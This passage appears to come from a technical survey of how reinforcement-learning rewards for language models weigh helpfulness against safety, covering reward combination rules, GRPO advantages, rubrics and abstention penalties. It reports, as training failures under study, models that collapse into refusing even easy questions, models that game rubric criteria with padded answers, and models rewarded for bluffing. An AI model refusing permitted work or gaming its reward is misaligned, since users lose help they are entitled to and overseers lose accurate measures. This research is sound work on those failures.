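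u = log σ(helpfulness) + log σ(safety)

In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two goals, and another beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. The raw scores for the two responses sum to exactly the same total, about 4.39. With the log-sigmoid sum and β = 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8.

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response to a single prompt. Helpful responses can still be more dangerous on average, as long as a rater who finds a given response helpful is no more or less likely than other raters to find that response safe. The assumption matters most for middling responses. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each goal, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and independence fixes it at 25%. The assumption hardly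 matters in the example above, where the balanced response is good on both goals 80 to 90% of the time and the other one 44 to 45%, however the judgements are related.

For the paracetamol prompt, the log-sigmoid sums are −0.44 for the good answer, −1.36 for the refusal and −2.13 for the harmful answer. The best policy at β = 1 gives 77% good answers, 15% refusals and 7% harmful answers. Raising the harmful answer's helpfulness score from 6 to 9 would add only 0.002 to its reward.

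Wang and colleagues tested the rule with the same small PaLM 2 policy and the same two reward models as in their single-goal experiments. A response won if it scored above the median of π0's responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to the larger T5-XXL reward model. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weights they tried. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than this baseline under both PPO and best-of-n with up to 191 samples per prompt. Its responses also tended to score similarly on the two goals, while the raw sum produced more responses that were strong on one and weak on the other.

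The log-sigmoid sum already led the raw sum when the policy had barely moved from π0. Wang and colleagues attribute this early lead to the combination rule, since reward hacking has little effect so close to π0. The lead grew much wider as the policy moved further away, which they attribute to reward hacking under the raw sum. The test favours their method because a win required doing well on both goals, which is what the log-sigmoid sum is designed to reward. A developer who valued the average of the two goals would see a smaller advantage, or none.

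The choice of references sets the balance between goals in the log-sigmoid sum, which has no weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness score level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that scores the response itself instead of asking whether the model was right to refuse. The reward is

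r = h · s

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for full compliance with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it explains why it can't and offers useful alternatives.

If h and s are the chances in the table, the products are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.12. The product always ranks responses in the same order as the log-sigmoid sum, because it is the exponential of that sum. The gaps between responses differ mostly at low scores, as they do between the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid of a single score. The factors also can't be negative, because multiplying raw scores of −2 on one goal and −3 on the other would give a response +6.

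Yuan and colleagues trained two models in a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained with safe-completions and the other to either comply or refuse. Human reviewers compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

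An AI grader scored the same two models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. It stayed about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing.

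The released models showed the same pattern. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older, refusal-trained o3. These two models also differ in many other ways, so the o4-mini comparison is better evidence.

Even that comparison provides little evidence about the effect of multiplying the scores, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers and its reward, unlike the one in refusal training, gave credit for alternatives. Yuan and colleagues report no run that added the same two scores instead.

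### Minimums and gates

A response can also simply get its worst score:

reward = min(h, s)

A gate instead checks one goal before counting the other. Meta used one in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models. Meta had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

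| Rule | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −0.44 | −1.36 | −2.13 |
| Product of chances | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Minimum of chances | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Gate at 0.15, for an untagged prompt | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The minimum and the gate agree here but can differ widely. A response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.2 scores 0.2 under the minimum but 0.9 under the gate, because its safety is just above the gate's threshold. Above that threshold, safety has no effect on the gate's score. Under the minimum, improving any goal other than the worst one doesn't raise the score.

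In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared a gate with a change of weights, although their goals were correct mathematics and short answers, not safety. They trained DeepSeek-R1 7B with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn, and the model learned it at the expense of correctness. Halving the weight on brevity changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by about one percentage point at most.

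The gate gave the brevity reward only when the answer was also correct. Under GRPO, the share of over-long answers on AIME rose from 2.1 to 29.2%, so brevity clearly no longer took priority. The gate changed the policy's priorities far more than the reward weights did. It did not reliably improve mathematical accuracy, which rose from 50.2 to 53.3% on AIME but fell on three of the other four benchmarks.

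Developers can mix these rules in a single reward. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to look up safety rules when they need them. The reward adds points for safety and compliance, subtracts points for faulty look-ups, and multiplies the total by factors that cancel it if the model invents rules or breaks the format. When a harmless prompt looks sensitive, a response earns 0.5 for being safe and another 1.0 for answering. An unsafe answer to such a prompt therefore earns 1.0 and a safe refusal 0.5, so the additive part still rewards compliance more than safety.

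### Constraints and an adjustable price

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. *Safe RLHF* (2023) turns this into a constrained problem. It trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmlessness comparisons, and then looks for the policy that solves

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

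To solve it, training maximises

average reward − λ · (average cost − d)

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes. When the measured cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also read images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost above the limit)

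where α sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, λ moves from 1 to 1.22. The method estimates the average from recent batches, and divides the combined update by 1 + λ so that it doesn't grow with the price.

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a cost model that sets the zero by treating each response's safety as a comparison with an imaginary response y0. A response counts as safe if its cost is at most 0.

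The definition of cost strongly affects how well a limit on average cost prevents harmful answers. Suppose the cost is the negative of the safety score, so the good answer has a cost of −2, the refusal −3 and the harmful answer 2, and the limit is 0. With β = 1 and no constraint, the best policy for helpfulness gives the harmful answer 98.6% of the time. As λ rises, the average cost falls, reaching 0 when λ is just over 1. The policy then gives 40.5% good answers, 7.6% refusals and 51.9% harmful answers. It meets the limit even though more than half its answers are harmful, because the negative costs of the safe responses offset the positive cost of the harmful ones.

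Now suppose a harmful answer gets a harm score of 1, any other answer gets 0, and the average score can be at most 5%. The weight on the harm score rises to about 7.2, and the policy gives 89% good answers, 6% refusals and 5% harmful answers.

In both cases the final policy is also the best policy for an ordinary scalar reward, helpfulness minus λ times cost. The constraint determines the value of λ. But the same λ applies to all prompts, so with an average limit a policy can also offset harm on one topic with extra caution on another.

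*BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements, reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs of Alpaca 7B's responses. This is weak evidence, because the costs were scored by the same kind of model that training optimises against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That would address the offsetting problem more directly.

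### Normalising before or after adding

Under GRPO, the order of operations matters too. GRPO standardises each response's total within its group, so the reward that varies most in the group can dominate the advantages, as *Decomposer* (2026) notes in a paper on turning music notation into programs. Liu and colleagues propose standardising each reward separately and adding the results, then rescaling over the whole batch. Take a group of two good answers, one refusal and one harmful answer, with raw scores and equal weights. Before the rescaling, the advantages are:

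| Method | Each good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Standardise each, then add (GDPO) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

GRPO strongly reinforces the harmful answer and gets no training signal from the good ones. Standardising each goal's scores separately makes the harmful answer's advantage negative, because helpfulness varies more than safety in this group, so each point of helpfulness counts for less. This is equivalent to giving safety a weight of 1.35, which is in the range that ranks the good answer first. The result is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another.

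Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different loss of information. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for each of two goals. GRPO gives the responses the same two advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case one response met both goals and the other met neither. Standardising each goal's scores separately and then adding the results makes the advantages twice as large in the second case as in the first.

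Liu and colleagues' method standardises each goal's rewards separately before adding them, but it doesn't recover every difference that GRPO misses. They describe a group of three responses in which two meet only the first goal and one meets only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They claim that their method would, but with equal weights the two sets of standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel to zero for every response.

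The new method usually did somewhat better than GRPO in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct format, and averaged the results of five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with the new method, and correct format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also separates more cases, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. In the mathematics experiments, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME with the new method and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so the new method barely reduced accuracy while cutting the share of over-long answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

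Separate standardisation can also inflate a trivial difference on one goal, just as GRPO can with a single score.

When every response in a group gets the same score for a goal, no order of operations lets the policy learn that goal from the group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward and found that half the groups of eight contained only unsafe responses. If a developer added a helpfulness reward, the policy would learn from such a group to give the most helpful of its unsafe answers. Multiplying the two rewards would prevent this by giving every response zero, but the policy would then learn nothing from the group. Chen and colleagues therefore also train the policy on a written safe answer to each harmful prompt.

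### Different rewards for different prompts

Some developers avoid setting an exchange rate between goals within a response by using one reward for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B this way with GRPO. The reward depended only on a moderation tool's harm scores for harmful prompts, and was the sigmoid of a general preference model's score for harmless ones. The trade-off between the goals then depends on the mix of prompts, and Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%.

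The paper says that splitting the rewards works better than using the preference model for every prompt, but its own comparison is less clear. The two approaches gave about equally good trade-offs between resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless questions. Splitting the rewards produced a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more, so its advantage was mainly greater control over the balance between the two goals.

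Both rewards are still needed when the reward is split. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the policy relied on refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports the same problem with a reward based only on its safety classifier. Qwen3 4B became almost perfectly safe, but by refusing very often. A combined reward that also penalised excessive refusal raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 without the frequent refusals.

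### Rubrics

Rubrics take the same problem from two goals to dozens. For each prompt, someone writes a list of criteria, such as "states the correct daily limit", and an AI judge checks the response against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of getting a reward from the list. Explicit aggregation judges each criterion separately and adds up the results:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

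Implicit aggregation shows the judge the whole list and asks for one overall score.

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total score. Judges often return graded scores, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even a judge that is right about every criterion may leave a larger gap between its scores for "met" and "not met" on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales the scores for each criterion within the group before adding them, much as Liu and colleagues do with whole rewards.

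A deeper problem is that a response can score well by meeting easy criteria while failing the one that matters. Suppose a paracetamol rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is stating the correct dose limit. A response that gets the limit wrong but meets the other nine earns 0.9, while a short response that gives the right limit and four related warnings earns 0.5.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect on medical advice by training Qwen3 4B with GRPO on the weighted sum. Coverage, the score on the detailed rubrics of a health benchmark, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote about four times as much. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which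 required that the referral not be buried in text.

The incentive was visible before training. The same paper edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the judge combined them. One version grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Another used implicit aggregation. A third method, ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a single description and added conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care.

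| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every change in how the criteria were combined helped, but shorter answers and new weights had almost no effect. Grouping works because meeting a criterion earns credit only if the rest of its group is also met. If the other two criteria in a group of three are each met half the time, independently, meeting the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time. A version of ProRubric with partial credit per group did about as well (36.3), so all-or-nothing credit was not essential. When all the criteria were merged into one group,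 about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

The effect varies by subject. In science, regrouping or rescoring the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording also mattered. In writing, the ordinary weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points. All the scores come from AI judges, and the models have 4 or 8 billion parameters.

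*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to contradict this. With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, changing the weights or adding a hierarchy improved the accuracy of rubric-based judging by at most 0.27 points. But that test applied the rules to existing responses, and sensible rules agree on most of those. Training searches for responses that score well, and when scores are summed, it finds responses that meet the easy criteria but fail the important one.

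### The scalar or the rule behind it

Every version of the medical reward produced one number per response, so the scalar form can't explain the differences between them. A single number can also express "both helpful and safe", as the product or the minimum of the two scores does.

A single score cannot represent strict priority, where any gain in safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness, if both goals vary continuously. In practice, judges use a limited number of grades, so a weighted sum can work. If safety (s) moves in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness (h) runs from 0 to 1, the sum 20s + h puts safety strictly first. A limit on how often the policy does harm is harder to express as a fixed score. The right penalty for harm depends on how often the policy currently does harm, so training has to keep measuring that rate.

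In the medical experiments, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Combining the same criteria in other ways recovered 8.9 to 10.7 of those points, which suggests that the combination rule caused roughly a third of the loss. The rest could come from the criteria, the judge or optimizing any single score. Supervised training on example answers from the same rubric dataset, with no reward, reached 66.3, which was higher than the untrained model and far above every combination rule. Because that run learned from complete answers, it doesn't show that the scalar reward caused the loss.

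## How large should the penalty for a bad response be?

A simple way to penalize harm heavily is to sort responses into three kinds and give each a fixed score: +1 for a good answer, 0 for a refusal and −k for a bad answer. The penalty ratio k is the number of good answers needed to make up for one bad one. The developer can't infer this ratio from comparisons, so has to choose it.

### The break-even risk

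Suppose a model's answer to some question has a chance p of being bad. Refusing earns 0, while answering earns on average

(1 − p) · 1 − p · k = 1 − p · (1 + k)

This is positive only if

p < 1/(1 + k)

So answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of a bad answer is below 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 3, 10% for k = 9 and 5% for k = 19. A developer who would accept a wrong dose in at most one answer in 20 should set k to 19. The rule is often called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to classify something.

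In the paracetamol example, π0 gives a harmful answer 25% of the time and a good one 50%, so a third of its answers are harmful. The break-even penalty is 2. Answering as π0 does earns more than always refusing if k is below 2, and less if k is above 2.

The score for refusing matters as much as the penalty. If a refusal scores a instead of 0, answering pays when p is below (1 − a)/(1 + k). With k = 9, lowering the score for a refusal from 0 to −0.5 raises the acceptable risk from 10% to 15%. (All of this assumes that the judge recognises every bad answer, which real judges don't.)

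### The effect of k on the best policy

With the KL penalty at β = 1, raising k from 1 to 5 nearly eliminates harmful answers without making refusals more common relative to good answers. The good answer's share is proportional to 0.5 · e and the refusal's to 0.25, so there are 5.4 good answers for every refusal, whatever the value of k.

This assumes that the policy can make harmful answers rarer without touching the good ones. Suppose instead that it can't tell them apart and can only decide how often to answer, with a third of the answers turning out harmful. The average reward for answering is then 2/3 − k/3, and the best policy looks very different:

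| What the policy can do | k | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell good from harmful | 1 | 79.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| Tell good from harmful | 5 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.1% |
| Tell good from harmful | 19 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Only answer or refuse | 1 | 53.8% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Only answer or refuse | 5 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| Only answer or refuse | 19 | 0.7% | 99.0% | 0.3% |

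Real policies fall between these cases. The number of good answers lost to a heavy penalty depends mostly on how well the policy distinguishes its bad answers from its good ones.

### The effect of k in a GRPO group

GRPO responds to k differently, because it standardises the rewards within each group. Here are the advantages in a group of eight with four good answers, two refusals and two harmful answers:

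| k | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 2 | +0.82 | 0 | −1.63 |
| 5 | +0.70 | +0.30 | −1.71 |
| 19 | +0.62 | +0.50 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty k from 1 to 5 hardly changes how strongly training discourages harmful answers, but it makes training encourage refusals instead of discouraging them. However large k gets, the advantage of harmful answers never falls below −1.73. As k grows, the advantages of good answers and refusals approach the same value, so training with a very heavy penalty barely favours good answers over refusals.

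The mean baseline causes the change of sign. A refusal scores 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average is negative. That happens exactly when more than 1/(1 + k) of the group's answers are bad, which is the break-even rule applied to the group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the refusal's advantage would still change sign, from −0.25 to +0.75.

Training favours refusals less as good answers replace harmful ones. With k = 5, a group of five good answers, two refusals and one harmful answer has an average reward of 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the refusals. In a group of six good answers and two refusals, the refusals have a normalised advantage of −1.73, so training discourages them. But if good and harmful answers decrease in the same proportion, the average reward stays negative and training keeps favouring refusals.

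When a group contains only two of the three kinds of answer, k has no effect on the advantages. In a group of six good and two harmful answers, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether k is 1 or 100, because standardising rewards that take only two different values removes both their level and the distance between them. The same holds for a group of refusals and harmful answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out what this does to a policy that rarely answers. A group of eight then usually contains at most one answer. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so training favours answering once the chance of being right exceeds 50%. When answers are common, the penalty still has an effect. On questions where the chance of being right lies between 50% and the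 intended threshold, training therefore raises a low answering rate and lowers a high one, and the policy settles in between. For example, if a policy is right 70% of the time, k = 9 should make it always refuse. With groups of eight and no KL penalty, it would instead answer just under half the time. Larger groups would lower that share.

### Scoring guesses and "I don't know"

The best measurements of k come from factual questions, where the bad response is a wrong answer and the refusal is "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, which is the case k = 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

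Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are graded and stating the threshold in each question's instructions. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Their paper lists 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.) Some national exams have used such penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold lets a model adapt to the penalty. Without it, the model will answer too often for some graders and too rarely for others, because no single way of behaving is best for every penalty.

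Kalai and colleagues propose this for evaluation, but researchers have also used such scores as training rewards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares runs whose penalty matches the threshold stated in the prompt with runs that use the same prompts but always apply the penalty for a 75% threshold.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest version, k = 1, with GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and compared this reward with a binary one that scored "I don't know" as −1, the same as a wrong answer. These are the results on CRAG for Llama when it could also read retrieved documents:

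| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

With the binary reward, the model learned to answer almost every question. The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by more than half, and the model still gave more right answers than before training. On a harder subset where almost no method produced the right answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

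GRPO reinforced abstentions in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and mostly discouraged them in groups that also contained a right answer. Wei and colleagues also tried giving +1 for "I don't know" on questions the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse, perhaps because the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Is k = 1 the best penalty?

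Wei and colleagues varied the score for abstaining while keeping the scores for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the abstention score as a setting to tune. By the break-even formula, abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 are equivalent to penalties of k = 1/3, 1 and 3, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

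| Equivalent k in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right − wrong | Right − 3 · wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral score is best, but they measure performance as right answers minus wrong ones, which sets k = 1. For a user who minds a wrong answer three times as much as they value a right one, the model trained with k = 3 does better.

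The table also allows a rough check of the break-even rule. When k rose from 1 to 3, the model stopped answering 9.7% of the questions, and 63% of the answers it gave up had been right. This fits the rule, under which a policy with well-calibrated confidence would give up exactly the answers with confidence between 50 and 75%. The step from k = 1/3 to k = 1 fits less well, because only 13% of the answers given up had been right. That is below the 25% break-even point for k = 1/3, so the run with the lowest penalty was still making guesses that its own reward should have discouraged. These figures are net differences between separate training runs, so small discrepancies mean little.

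*TIAR* (2026) criticises the three-valued reward for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. It makes the score for abstaining depend on the question, from +1 if every attempt fails, through 0 if half succeed, to −1 if all succeed. This widens the gap between the scores for abstaining and attempting but leaves the threshold at 50%. On a question with a 30% success rate, for example, attempts earn −0.4 on average and abstaining earns +0.4, and at a 70% success rate the two scores are reversed. A developer who wants a different threshold still has to change k or add a constant.

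It can also make sense to penalise abstaining more than answering wrongly. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model loses 1 point for saying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, but loses nothing for a wrong answer. On a question that can't be answered, such as one with missing information, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. Under these scores, a model should attempt any question that probably has an answer, even if it has no chance of getting it right. The reward therefore trains the model to recognise unanswerable questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

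### When the penalty makes a model refuse everything

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the break-even formula directly. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered primary-school mathematics problems and could say "I don't know" instead. At the start, 70.1% of its answers to the training problems were right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation:

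| k | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Held-out problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 97 to 99% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or less |

At k = 2.9, the accuracy of the model's answers started below the threshold, but the model kept answering because training raised that accuracy above 75% within 40 steps. At k = 9.4, accuracy reached only 77 to 80% before the model stopped answering. By the end, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

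The model made something close to a single decision for all problems, based on its average accuracy. If it had applied break-even reasoning to each problem separately, it would have kept answering the easy ones. At k = 2.9 it did distinguish between problems to some extent, declining 11% of those it had originally found hard and 1% of the others.

Che and colleagues showed with a control that penalties on hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median chance of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer the same questions, the model still got 94 to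 97% of them right. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median chance of answering stayed at 100%.

The KL penalty did not prevent this, for two reasons. First, always refusing adds only a small penalty. If π0 answers 88% of the time, the divergence is 2.1, which lowers the objective by 0.02 at β = 0.01. Second, the penalty's effect weakens as the policy moves away from π0. The effects of the reward and the KL penalty on the decision to answer both contain the factor P · (1 − P), where P is the chance of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Once the model almost never answers, it can't learn from the reward that easy questions are worth answering, and the KL penalty can't bring it back in any reasonable time. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and took about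 6,000 more to begin answering easy questions again.

*KARL* (2026) reports a similar "abstention trap", in which models trained with the plain k = 1 reward often ended up abstaining on every question. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early training, and under GRPO a smaller penalty makes no difference in such groups.

It is not fully clear why Wei and colleagues' models avoided collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering may have earned points on average in their training data, perhaps because the model could read retrieved documents. That can't easily explain the runs without documents. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B got 30.6% of the CRAG test questions right and 48.1% wrong, so answering lost points on average at k = 1. After training, it still answered a third of the questions, and about three-quarters of those answers were right. A policy that loses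 points on average when it answers seems to be at risk of collapse, but it doesn't always collapse. The outcome probably also depends on how well the policy separates easy questions from hard ones.

### Starting with a lighter penalty

The surviving run at k = 2.9 suggests raising the penalty only after the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems, where the model had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. If the statement didn't follow, the model could falsely claim that it did and get a guaranteed reward, or try to show that it didn't and get a larger reward only if a checker accepted the reasoning. The guaranteed reward here is for bluffing instead of refusing, but the arithmetic is the same. The rewards were equivalent to k = 2.6, so trying earned more on average only if more than 72% of attempts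 succeeded.

The starting model succeeded in 66% of its attempts. When trained with these rewards from the start, it attempted only 4 to 15% of such problems after 40 steps and recovered to 20 to 47% after 160. Another copy first trained with no reward for bluffing, which raised its success rate to 77%. When it then trained with the same rewards as the first, it never fell below 67% and ended at 78 to 82%. Each setup had three runs.

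A control experiment shows that the model's improvement at the task made the difference. In three runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with the same probability of reward as the starting model's attempts, so getting better at the task did not increase the reward. By the end of all three runs, the model almost never attempted the task.

A penalty that is too small causes other errors. In a related experiment, two code models could either call a program correct for a guaranteed reward or call it buggy and try to supply an input that made it fail. When the rewards were equivalent to a k of about 0.3, both models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy, compared with 20–26% before training.

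### Training the confidence instead of the decision

A developer can also leave k out of training altogether. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1, with this reward:

reward = α · y + 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The last part is based on the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold k/(1 + k) only when the model is in use, so they can change k without retraining the model.

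The correctness term is necessary because without it a model can get a higher reward by always being wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that always answers wrongly and reports 0% gets 1. With α = 2, the averages become 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise adds a Brier score to a reward for correct answers.

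On the same kind of question mixture that had led the model to stop answering, this reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of questions that cleared the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added layer, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words. The method also needs outcomes that a developer can check, such as a paracetamol dose, but many harmful responses have no right answer to compare with.

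### KTO and loss aversion

Another way to weight bad responses more heavily comes from psychology. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more. Their 1992 formula for the value of a gain or loss of size z is

value = z^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · z^0.88 for a loss

where the numbers are medians across the people they studied. Leaving aside how people distort probabilities, someone with these values would need a chance of winning about $250 to accept an equal chance of losing $100.

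Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this idea. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs no pairs, only responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it uses the log-ratio ρ = log(π(y)/π0(y)) as an implicit reward, and it takes an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies, z0, as the reference point. Training raises these values:

desirable response: λ_D · σ(β · (ρ − z0))

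undesirable response: λ_U · σ(β · (z0 − ρ))

The sigmoid replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which made training unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U represent loss aversion, and the ratio λ_U/λ_D corresponds to k.

Suppose raters disagree about a response, and a share b of its labels are "undesirable". Both sigmoids have the same slope at any given ρ, so with z0 held fixed, the net push on the response is proportional to λ_D · (1 − b) − λ_U · b. Training makes the response more likely only if b is below 1/(1 + λ_U/λ_D), which is the same break-even formula as before. With equal weights, more than half of the labels must be favourable, and with a λ_U/λ_D ratio of 2.25, at least 69% must be.

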